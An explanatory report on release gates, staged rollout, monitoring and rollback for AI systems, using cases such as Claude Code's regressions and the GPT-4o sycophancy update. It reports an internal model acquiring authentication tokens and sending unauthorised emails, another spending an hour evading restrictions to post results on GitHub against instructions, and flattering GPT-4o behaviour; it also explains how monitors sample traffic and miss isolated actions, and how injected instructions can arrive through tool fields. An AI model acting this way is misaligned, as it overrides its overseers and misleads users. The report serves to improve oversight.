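At least one change was live for 41 of the 47 days from 4 March to 20 April, and two overlapped for 12 days. Each affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not easily distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback.

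The first change deliberately traded some intelligence for speed. At high reasoning effort, Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly less intelligent on most tasks but much faster, so the company made it the default. Anthropic knew about the loss but misjudged how much users would mind. It added notices explaining how to change the setting, but most users stayed on medium. Choosing a default is therefore a release decision for most users, even when they are free to change it.

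The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning so that the model can refer back to why it made each edit. Anthropic wanted to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, so that the session would resume faster. Instead, the software deleted it at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less of its earlier reasoning, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

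This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions. Engineers therefore missed it even when they tested public builds, and they took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

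Idle sessions, which Anthropic describes as a corner case, were normal for at least one user. Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 such sessions open at the time and estimated that he sent more prompts to old sessions than to new ones. A developer can count how often users resume old sessions before deciding what to test. A useful test here would have moved the clock forward an hour, continued the session for several turns, and checked that the earlier reasoning was still there.

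The third change added two sentences to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final responses, unless a task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing found no regressions. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limits. The postmortem doesn't give the number of tasks, and reliably detecting a drop this small can take hundreds or thousands of them. Chance is a less likely explanation, though, because the drop appeared in both models.

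A release gate that applied only to new models would have missed the first two changes, because both affected models already in use. The third change, to Claude Code's prompt, was released on the same day as Opus 4.7, so the gate would have been running. But if reviewers had tested Opus 4.7 through the API, without that prompt, the results would have looked normal. The prompt also affected two older models, which reviewers of Opus 4.7 would have had no reason to retest. A deployer that had built an agent with Anthropic's kit and pinned only the model version could also have been exposed to these faults.

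Anthropic promised to run broad evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. New tools will make prompt changes easier to review and audit, and more staff will use the exact public build. Any change that might make Claude less intelligent will get broader tests, a waiting period and a gradual rollout. Anthropic is also improving its automated code reviewer. When given the faulty code and the related repositories, the reviewer found the idle-session bug using Opus 4.7 but missed it using Opus 4.6.

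These controls suit the second and third faults well. More tests are less likely to prevent the first, since the existing tests had already measured the loss. A gradual rollout would help more, because it would show whether users prefer the faster version before everyone has it.

Users still had no easy way to see what had changed. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a user who thought Anthropic should at least tell people when the system prompt changes. Another reported that the length limits were still in the prompt after Anthropic announced their removal. A public, versioned record of prompts would settle such disputes quickly.

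InfoQ also describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 Claude Code session files, which found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first. The postmortem doesn't confirm all of Laurenzo's claims, but deployers can use the same method. The company could track how many records the email assistant reads before it replies. A sudden fall would be an easily tracked warning sign, which is especially useful in automated work, where a drop in quality may go unnoticed for several steps.

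### Changes the deployer did not make

The company can pin a model version, but it relies on the provider to keep serving the same thing under that name. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists further training, model compression and a new system prompt among the possible hidden changes. Providers also update products openly without renaming them, as OpenAI did in April 2025 with a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering.

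There is good evidence that models served through APIs change without notice. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked 189 endpoints (each is one model as served by one provider) from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints (15%), even though they tracked each endpoint for less than three months on average. That is 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year.

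A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a list of candidates with different probabilities. Some services return the most likely candidates and the logarithms of their probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues sent each endpoint the single letter "x", asked for one token, and recorded these numbers. The numbers vary a little even when nothing has changed, partly because the service processes several customers' requests together. The researchers therefore compared the average of 24 readings with that of the next 24, and reported only shifts far larger than the endpoint's usual variation.

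In tests on models the researchers had altered, this method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods.

The rate of suspected changes varied by provider. Fireworks had 2.2 per endpoint per year. OpenAI had none in 6.9 endpoint-years, which by the rule of three is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 a year. All but three of the 37 changes affected models with public weights, which customers might expect to be stable because anyone can keep a copy. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, two providers didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details, though one of those, Nebius AI, added that it makes changes regularly.

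No provider confirmed a change, so some of the 37 may be false alarms. The method also can't show whether a change made answers worse, or whether the change was in the model or only in the hardware. It works only where the service returns probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on one large marketplace did so.

The company should therefore run its regression suite whenever such a test detects a shift in the model's probabilities, and use the results to judge whether the change matters. If the provider hides the probabilities, the company can run a fixed set of tasks every week on an unchanged release. If the score falls and nothing in the release record has changed, something outside the company's control has probably changed. Anthropic similarly suggests running a coding agent's suite on a schedule as well as after each edit.

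The model judge may be the cause, since its provider can change it too. To check, the company can use the judge to regrade some of last month's stored replies. If their scores have also fallen, the judge has changed and the assistant may be fine.

Pinning stops working when the provider retires the model. A full exercise might take two weeks and the repairs another four, so a company with only two weeks' notice can't finish both. The company should start testing a replacement when it becomes available instead of waiting for the retirement notice. If no replacement has passed by the deadline, the assistant can go back to drafting, using the best candidate so far. The company should also check its rollback plan, because it can't return users to a release that uses the retired model.

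Third-party tools can also change without the company noticing. For example, the assistant might look up parcels with a courier's tracking tool that returns a date and a status. If the courier adds a field for delivery notes that any sender can fill in, an attacker can hide an instruction there, even though the company has changed nothing. The harness can prevent this by passing on only the fields the company has tested and raising an alert when a new one appears. It should treat a change in a tool's description the same way, since the description is part of the model's instructions.

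Contracts can also help by requiring the provider to notify customers of changes to the model, filters, default settings and tools, and to let them stay on the old version for a period. They should still let the provider fix a dangerous security hole immediately and give notice the same day.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers of models and tools to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt. CERRE notes that the Act contains few rules on how firms should tell each other about modifications. In *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr suggests that voluntary model contract terms from the EU's AI Office could help. A small deployer rarely has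 the bargaining power to get such terms, so it will depend more on its own tests.

### Two legal answers

Regulators also have to decide which updates need a new approval. Firms would put off useful repairs if every update needed one, but without any new approvals, the product in use would soon differ from the one that was approved.

The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification", even if the same customer keeps using it, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*. A substantial modification is a change made after the system's release that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. The July 2026 amendment replaced another paragraph of Article 43 but did not change this rule. A customer who makes a substantial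 modification legally becomes the system's provider and takes on the provider's duties.

One of CERRE's examples would probably require a new review. A retailer buys a tool that the provider has assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer's HR department then starts using it to evaluate existing employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. The tool's purpose has changed, and the initial assessment covered none of the new data or functions.

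Suppose a hospital uses a system that estimates patients' risk before surgery, and its provider recalibrates it on more recent patients under a plan declared in advance. This update probably doesn't require a new review, but it could still cause harm. A second system that uses the risk scores to set the sensitivity of its alarms after surgery may now miss patients who are getting worse, although nobody has changed that system. A company should therefore also retest any system that uses the output of the one it has changed.

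Many cases fall in between. If a vendor replaces the model inside a hiring tool, the need for a new review depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated the replacement. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on such cases.

The Act's wording is also ambiguous. Its definition covers changes that affect compliance, but *Recital 128*, part of the explanatory preamble, refers to changes that "may" affect it, such as a new operating system. AESIA's *Conformity assessment guideline* (2025), non-binding advice from Spain's AI supervisor, uses the broader wording. This reading seems more practical, because a provider often can't know whether a change has affected compliance until it has tested the new version.

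The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves some future changes to medical devices in advance. A manufacturer applying to market a device that uses AI can include a predetermined change control plan. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each. The guidance also sets out when a modification still needs a new application, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

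Suppose a device finds suspicious spots in lung scans. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain it for new scanners, as long as it still finds at least 95% of the spots in a fixed set of test scans. A retrained version that finds only 93% is outside the plan. If the manufacturer wants the device to detect heart disease as well, the manufacturer must submit a new application, however well the new version performs.

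Both systems reward firms that plan ahead, but they differ in who checks the plan. For most stand-alone uses in the EU, the provider assesses itself, so it can write a generous plan and approve it itself. The FDA reviews the plan before the manufacturer can use it, which protects better against vague promises such as "we may improve the model from time to time". Even a good plan is limited by its tests. Anthropic planned to delete old reasoning only once, and a plan that described this accurately would still have let the bug through unless its tests included idle sessions.

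The company with the email assistant can borrow the FDA's approach for routine changes. A standing approval might read: "Customer service may replace the refund policy document if the assistant answers all 40 refund tasks correctly under the new policy and no veto check fails. The refund cap stays at $200." Once the executive signs this, changing the returns period from 30 days to 28 doesn't require a meeting. Raising the cap to $500 would still need a new decision.

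### Why small changes need a combined test

Standing approvals make small changes easy, so the company will make more of them. Ten changes can each pass their own test and still cause a serious fault together. Anthropic found that limits on reply length, combined with other prompt changes, had hurt coding quality.

Suppose the company lets the assistant read attachments in March and remember past conversations in April. In March, testers check that a hidden instruction in an attachment can't affect the reply. In April, they check that the assistant remembers order numbers correctly. Nobody checks whether an instruction in an attachment can enter the memory and affect a reply a week later. Ten changes produce 45 pairs and 1,024 combinations, so testing them all is impractical. The company should test the combination that customers will use.

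Small losses also add up. Suppose each of ten changes breaks 1% of tasks and fixes 0.5%. Detecting one of these half-point losses would take about 4,700 tasks, even if both versions attempt the same tasks, so the regression suite will nearly always miss it. If the effects add, the ten changes together break 10% of tasks and fix 5%. The company can detect that five-point loss with about 470 tasks by comparing the current release with the one before the first change.

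If the combined test fails, engineers can remove the changes one at a time to find the cause, as Anthropic did with the lines of its prompt. This is much easier if the release record lists every change since the last full review.

### Matching each change to a review

The email assistant needs three levels of review. A quick regression run is automatic and covers the whole test suite. A targeted exercise adds a day or two of tests and attacks on the part that changed. A full review repeats every step required before the assistant could send emails on its own, including the red-team exercise and the executive's approval.

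For borderline cases, the company can adapt two questions from draft EU cybersecurity guidance, which CERRE summarises. Does the change give attackers a new way in or make a new kind of attack possible? Does it make a known risk more likely or more harmful? If the answer to either is yes, a quick run isn't enough.

| Change to the email assistant | Review | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Small edit to the prompt** | Quick regression run | The whole suite, since the edit may affect unrelated tasks |
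| **New version of the refund policy** | Quick regression run | Refund tasks, with answers updated to match |
| **Unexplained shift in a scheduled test** | Quick regression run, then a targeted exercise if results are worse | The model, the judge and outside tools |
| **Lower reasoning effort** | Targeted exercise | Long and difficult complaints, and whether customers notice |
| **New code for handling old conversations** | Targeted exercise | Conversations that resume after an hour, a day and a week |
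| **Looser or stricter safety filter** | Targeted exercise | Past attacks, and harmless emails that the filter might block |
| **New tool that only reads data, or new fields in an old one** | Targeted exercise | Hidden instructions in every field that outsiders can write |
| **Memory of a customer's past emails** | Targeted exercise | False claims that persist, and leaks between customers |
| **Customers who write in a new language** | Targeted exercise | The same requests in both languages, with a fluent speaker as a tester |
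| **New model version, including a forced replacement** | Full review | Everything, with the prompt and tools that customers will use |
| **Higher refund cap, or a tool that takes new actions** | Full review | The worst harm that the new power makes possible |
| **New purpose, such as handling injury claims** | Full review | The risk level and legal duties, before any other tests |
| **Ten small changes, or three months since the last combined test** | Combined test: a large regression run and a targeted exercise | The current release against the last fully reviewed one |

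## Staged release, monitoring and rollback

Even a full review can miss faults that appear only when customers use the new email assistant, so the company shouldn't release it to everyone on the same day. In a staged release, the company gives the assistant to successively larger groups and decides between stages whether to continue. This limits how many people a missed fault can hurt.

### Five stages for the email assistant

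| Stage | Entry test | Evidence gathered | Stop if | Who may stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Replay of past complaints** | The regression suite passes | Differences from what employees did in 2,000 old cases | Any veto check fails | The test engineer |
| **Running beside the live system** | Staff have explained every serious difference in the replay | Replies to new emails, which the software records but doesn't send | A veto check fails, or serious differences become more common | The engineer or the team leader |
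| **Staff use** | Two weeks beside the live system without a veto failure | Replies to employees about their own orders | A veto check fails, or staff can't reach a person when they need one | Any employee |
| **1% of customers, then 10%** | The full review, a rollback test and the executive's approval | Wrong promises, complaints and repeat emails, compared with other customers | One leak, one refund above the cap, or clearly more wrong replies | Any customer service employee, or the software |
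| **General release** | A month at 10% without a stop | The same, plus changes in who writes and why | The same | The same |

In a replay, the test copy has to show each customer's record as it stood when the email arrived. Otherwise the assistant may see that an employee later granted the refund and copy that decision. Employees also make mistakes, so the assistant isn't always wrong when its reply differs from theirs. A replay also can't test much beyond the first reply, because nobody knows how the customer would have responded to a different one.

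Running the assistant beside the live system, which engineers call shadow mode, solves some of these problems. The assistant receives each new email when an employee does, and the software records what it would have done. The employee shouldn't see the result, because someone who reads a fluent draft may accept a refund decision they wouldn't have made alone. Independent answers are therefore a better comparison than corrected drafts. The software also has to simulate the effects of the assistant's actions. If the assistant tries to change an address and then finds the old one still on file, its next steps will be unrealistic.

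Staff are good at noticing odd behaviour, but they don't use a system the way angry customers do. They can also miss bugs, as Anthropic's employees did when they used Claude Code without catching the one in idle sessions. Companies can release a system to staff in stages too. Microsoft piloted GitHub Copilot, its programming assistant, with a few of its own teams before extending it to more, and limited which models could work on sensitive code.

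The company should choose the first customers at random instead of asking for volunteers, and keep each of them on the same version. It should compare them with other customers in the same weeks, since complaints rise after Christmas whichever version is running. If the company receives 10,000 emails a month, a 1% stage covers only 100 of them, far too few to reveal a rare leak. Each stage should also last at least three weeks, because a customer who was falsely promised a refund may not realize until then that it isn't coming.

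Stopping a release should be easier than restarting it. If an employee stops the assistant by mistake, the company has to send drafts by hand for an afternoon. That does much less harm than an employee seeing a leak and waiting for permission to act. Only the executive who approved the release should be able to restart it.

The company can widen an agent's powers in stages, as well as its audience. The assistant might start with no power to promise refunds, then promise up to $20, and reach the $200 cap last. Assuming at most one refund per email, wrong refunds can cost up to $2,000 a month with 100 emails a month and a $20 cap, and up to $2 million with 10,000 emails and a $200 cap. It's best to widen the audience and the powers at different times, because if both change at once and errors rise, the company won't know which change to reverse.

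A developer can also give a small group capabilities that it withholds from the general public. For example, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has extra safeguards that block high-risk tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 has relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners.

### Copilot Cowork and Copilot Health

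Early access to Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's email and calendar agent, lasted from late March to June 2026. According to Microsoft, this stage limited exposure while the team collected feedback and checked that its safety measures worked in practice. Cowork can use only the data and capabilities its user already has. Microsoft doesn't describe any difference between what Cowork could do in March and in June, so the stages may have differed only in who had access.

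Copilot Health answers medical questions using people's health records and data from wearable devices. Before release, more than 250 licensed clinicians from over two dozen countries helped evaluate it, along with members of the public. One risk was that it would answer before it had enough information. For example, somebody who asks about calf pain may not mention a recent long flight. The team therefore designed the product to ask follow-up questions. In May 2026 Microsoft opened it to selected US users aged 18 and older, to match the group in its earlier user research. This was a sensible first audience, though the results may not apply to teenagers or people in other countries.

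Neither case study gives the number of users at each stage, the results the team needed before it could expand access, what would have stopped the release, or who could have stopped it. Neither reports a fault that early users found. Cowork spent two to three months in early access, but outsiders can't tell whether anything that happened in those months could have changed the decision to release it.

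Microsoft gives slightly more detail about Ask Microsoft, an agent that answers customers' questions on its websites. The team compares versions on live traffic, can pause or reverse a change, and halts deployment if the results of automated tests for safety and faithfulness to sources fall below a quality threshold, which Microsoft doesn't publish.

### When staff use is itself a release

Staff use is a cautious early stage for the email assistant, because the assistant gives employees few powers they didn't already have. But staff use of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in existence, needs its own release gate. The developer's staff may connect the model to source code, training data and security systems, where it could do serious harm even with no outside users.

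A gate that applies only at public release would not cover models that developers keep internal. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic was keeping one such model, which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos.

Early staff use can also reveal dangerous behaviour. In February 2026, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 more than any other model internally, including for coding and generating data. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* reports that the model aggressively acquired authentication tokens (codes that give software access to an account) during an internal pilot. In rare cases it also sent emails without authorisation.

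Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a review before internal deployment. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz summarises and criticises the report in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic first deployed Model 2 for a limited set of internal uses with better controls. The review was short and consisted mostly of discussions among key people, and most or all of the evidence came from earlier versions of the model, saved during training. Mowshowitz welcomes the review but suggests that the main review should perhaps happen before internal deployment, since wide internal use may be the most dangerous step. His suggestion seems right for a model that could weaken its developer's security, because a later review can't undo the damage.

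Comparable accounts from OpenAI and Google DeepMind are hard to find. Microsoft's published examples of staged rollouts to staff are more about finished products, such as GitHub Copilot, than about newly trained frontier models.

Companies can also apply weaker controls to people who are insiders only in name. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting meant for internal use that also applied to platforms where contractors rated Claude's answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people vetted by outside vendors had access without the bioweapon filters. The setting turned off both the blocking and the logging of flagged messages, so finding them later required searching the raw transcripts.

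Anthropic extended its monitoring to most internal use of frontier agents in August 2026, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The company was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced a further limit on staff use. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) committed the company to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research on making later models more capable. The commitment is an experiment, and its wording allows staff to use the model for other work during those days.

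The main reason is that AI already helps build its successors. If each new model immediately speeds up work on the next one, development could become too fast for people to control. Amodei compares the wait to a "control rod", which slows a nuclear reaction. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an earlier essay, argued more generally that work on preventing risks needs time to catch up with what models can do.

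METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei recommends that the whole industry wait 60 to 90 days, and says Anthropic may extend its own wait. The company had also postponed full internal deployment of one frontier model. It paused the general release of new ones so that safety and security measures could keep pace, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

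Outside assessments suggest that a 14-day wait would slow AI progress only slightly. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that keeping the wait throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) calculates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Researchers would lose little because they could keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly behind. Both estimates rely on modelling by the AI Futures Project, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

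Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if six more generations of models lead to a loss of control, and all progress stops during each 14-day wait, the total delay is 6 × 14 = 84 days. He considers this hopelessly inadequate and thinks Anthropic should be willing to stop without guarantees from its competitors. Lifland also wants a longer wait, but sees some value in practising the technique.

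The two-week wait could still be useful as a release gate, because it is long enough for a serious red-team exercise. But as worded, the commitment sets a date but specifies no tests. It would be a stronger check if capabilities research could begin only after the model had passed specified tests, however long that took.

### What monitoring can detect

After release, the easiest faults to detect are the errors that software logs, such as a failed refund request. Many wrong replies don't log an error, so employees should read a random sample of the assistant's replies each week.

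Customers report only some wrong replies, and they report them late. The company can use the random sample to estimate what fraction of customers complain after a wrong reply. If one in 20 does, five complaints in a week suggest that about 100 customers received wrong replies.

For an agent, the company should also watch for unusual actions. If the assistant normally opens one to three records per email and suddenly opens 40, software should suspend it before the reply goes out. This check won't catch an attacker who steals one invoice at a time.

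Performance can also fall because customers' emails change, which engineers call drift. Suppose the assistant correctly handles 98% of refund requests, 95% of delivery questions and 80% of safety complaints. If these make up 60%, 30% and 10% of emails, the overall success rate is about 95%. If a product recall changes the shares to 45%, 30% and 25%, the rate falls to under 93%, although the assistant is no worse at any of the three. The company can detect this by comparing each month's mix of emails with the mix it used in testing. It should make the same comparison for languages and for the documents the assistant retrieves.

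Large developers use models to monitor other models. One of Anthropic's internal monitors reads the outputs of most internal users' agents, including their reasoning. Another also reads the prompts, but samples only a quarter of the relevant traffic from common coding agents. This sampling makes it much better at catching repeated bad actions than isolated ones. If an agent takes ten bad actions, a random quarter of the traffic has a 94% chance of including at least one of them, but if it takes only one, the chance is 25%.

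A second filtering stage removes false alarms, and researchers read about 50 of the remaining alerts a week. Mowshowitz reports that this stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems. Nobody could read all the alerts, so Anthropic had to accept missing some real problems, but it should regularly check a sample of the discarded alerts.

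Good logs let a company search for problems that its monitors missed. Anthropic didn't notice that models in some of its security tests could reach the open internet until events at OpenAI prompted it to check its past transcripts. It scanned about 481 million of them and found four such tests, all built by the same outside partner, according to Stan (2026) in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

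Microsoft had a similar experience when outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the standard audit log. A separate logging system had recorded the activity, so Microsoft could analyse more than 90 million entries. It found no evidence of customer harm and no confirmed exploitation, and it repaired the audit log.

### From an incident to a new test

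Microsoft's security response centre received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025, and over 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Of these cases, 28% were not vulnerabilities, 7% were not safety harms, and staff couldn't reproduce another 4.5%. Information disclosure made up 21%, and harm from AI-generated content or behaviour made up 13%. The totals can't show whether the products became safer, because they also depend on how many people look for faults and report them.

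Microsoft used the cases to adjust its safeguards, but doesn't report how many led to new tests. For the email assistant, suppose a customer complains that it promised a refund on a gift card, which the policy forbids. The company could turn this into a test as follows:

1. Save the release number, the email, the retrieved documents and the assistant's memory before anything changes.
2. Search the log for other customers who received the same promise.
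3. Reproduce the fault on a test copy, with several trials in case it happens only sometimes.
4. Replace the customer's personal details and write a success rule, such as "offers no refund on the gift card and explains why".
5. Check that the faulty release fails the test and the repaired one passes.
6. Add a similar request that the assistant should grant.

The first step is easy to neglect when a customer is waiting. If somebody corrects the policy document before saving the old version, engineers may never find out why the assistant made the promise.

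### Rolling back an agent

Rolling back a chatbot mostly means restoring the old version, as OpenAI did after a GPT-4o update made the model flatter users. An agent also leaves changes in other systems. Suppose the company releases a faulty version on Monday morning and restores the old one at 2 p.m. By then the assistant has sent 60 emails, changed 12 delivery addresses and stored a false note that a customer is entitled to free returns. The old version reads the same memory, so it may repeat the false claim in its next draft.

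| What the assistant did | What software can do | What staff still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| **Changed an address** | Restore the previous value | Check parcels already on their way |
| **Stored a false memory** | Delete everything the faulty release stored | Check replies that relied on it |
| **Promised a refund** | Cancel a payment that hasn't gone out | Honour the promise or explain the mistake |
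| **Sent an invoice to a stranger** | Nothing | Tell the affected customer and ask the stranger to delete it |

Restoring Sunday's backup would fix the addresses, but it would also erase every legitimate change that customers and staff made on Monday. An action log allows a selective repair. It should record the release number, the time, the email that prompted each action, and the record's contents before and after. Staff can then reverse the 12 address changes one by one, skipping any record that a customer has since corrected. The assistant shouldn't be able to edit this log.

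The stop has to work even if the assistant is behaving badly, so it can't be an instruction in the prompt. The assistant should have its own account, whose credentials the company can revoke at the mail server and the refund system. If it shares an employee's login, revoking that login locks the employee out too, and people will hesitate to do it. The company also has to cancel queued emails and revoke any tokens the assistant obtained or passed to other agents. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends similar controls, including narrowly limited credentials, versioned logs, and a way for people to take over.

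A rate limit reduces the harm an assistant can do before someone stops it. At 10,000 emails a month, the assistant sends about 14 an hour, so it would normally send about ten more if stopping it took 45 minutes. An assistant stuck in a loop could send thousands in that time, but a hard limit of 60 an hour would hold it to 45.

The company should rehearse the whole procedure before general release and a few times a year after that. It should measure the time from the first alarm to the last outgoing email, and hold at least one rehearsal on a Saturday night, when the engineer who knows the refund system is away. Rehearsals should also test whether employees can take over the work. The assistant handles about 330 emails a day, and checking that many drafts by hand may take more people than the company has kept.

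## Why release gates weaken and what keeps them working

A company with a well-rehearsed rollback may be tempted to approve doubtful releases because it can reverse them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, even though some testers were uneasy about it. The company began withdrawing the update four days later. OpenAI has described the decision in unusual detail.

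### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI concluded in its postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that the changes together had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, behaviour that researchers call sycophancy.

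Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model without real users, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch focused mostly on malicious users. The gate had no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it.

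The warning came from expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model before launch. Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but they didn't explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI chose its users' approval over its testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call". Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after the postmortem, also considers this the biggest mistake.

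The user ratings were weaker evidence than they seemed, because OpenAI had used thumbs-up data to train the update and also measured thumbs-up rates in its A/B tests. If the training had taught the model to please people without helping them, the A/B tests could still have shown good results. A gate needs at least one measure that the developers haven't trained the model to improve.

It's harder to say how much weight the testers' unease deserved, because OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. If they feel uneasy about half of all good updates, unease alone is a poor reason to reject one, but it still justifies holding the update for a few days while someone works out what feels wrong and tests for it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists public test sets for sycophancy that could have helped.

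OpenAI acted quickly once it recognised the problem:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| **Thursday 24 April** | OpenAI starts to release the update |
| **Friday 25 April** | It completes the release |
| **Sunday 27 April** | After two days of monitoring, staff see that the behaviour is wrong, and late that night they change the system prompt to reduce the harm |
| **Monday 28 April** | OpenAI starts a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours |

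By then, users had reported that ChatGPT endorsed a decision to stop taking medication and, after an hour's conversation, insisted that one user was a divine messenger.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality issues, as reasons to block a launch. It would block launches based on testers' impressions or indirect measures, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release gate, to try some updates on volunteers first, and to announce even subtle updates.

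Outsiders can't easily tell how well OpenAI has kept these promises. According to Georgetown Law, by July 2025 the company had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and hadn't arranged independent verification. The clearest later sign of change is in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes how the company paused staff access to a model because of its behaviour, though staff were already using it by then. It is hard to find a public example of the situation the promise was about, in which OpenAI blocks a launch because testers disliked a model that users liked.

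### Whether fast reversal is good enough

One could argue that the mistake didn't matter much, because OpenAI softened the behaviour within about three days and removed it within about five. Real use also reveals some problems that further testing would miss.

The 2026 case supports this view better than GPT-4o does. OpenAI gave a limited group of staff a model designed to work on its own for long periods, and the company's existing evaluations had missed several new kinds of failure. In one internal test, staff told the model to post its results from a public programming benchmark only to Slack, an office messaging service. The benchmark's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions, then posted the results on GitHub.

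OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new evaluations. It also trained the model to retain instructions for longer and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause it. In the first few weeks after restoring access, the company saw no serious circumvention of its safeguards.

However, OpenAI couldn't fully reverse even this small incident. It quickly closed the GitHub post, but several people working on the same benchmark had already seen it and used the idea in their own entries, some of which set records. No one was harmed, but a leaked customer list could spread in the same way.

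The number of users matters too. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If, hypothetically, 100 million of them used the new version before the rollback and one in 100,000 made a harmful decision because of it, that would be 1,000 people. Restoring the old version wouldn't reverse their decisions.

Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports that Robinson, an OpenAI safety employee, resigned and criticised "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing systems and strengthening their safeguards when problems emerge.

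Reversing a release quickly is a reasonable safeguard when few people have access and staff are watching closely, as in the 2026 case, but it is a poor substitute for a gate when an update reaches everybody in two days.

### Deadlines and waivers

Time pressure has been reported at OpenAI, though the GPT-4o postmortem doesn't list a deadline as a cause. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Evaluators sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One tester quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* thought the company should be more cautious, not less. In response to questions, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework, its rules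 for severe risks.

Testing time is only a rough guide to quality, since software can now run tests in hours that once took weeks. An extra month wouldn't have revealed GPT-4o's sycophancy if OpenAI had spent it repeating the same tests. But a team with four days left will find it hard to follow up a tester's vague doubt.

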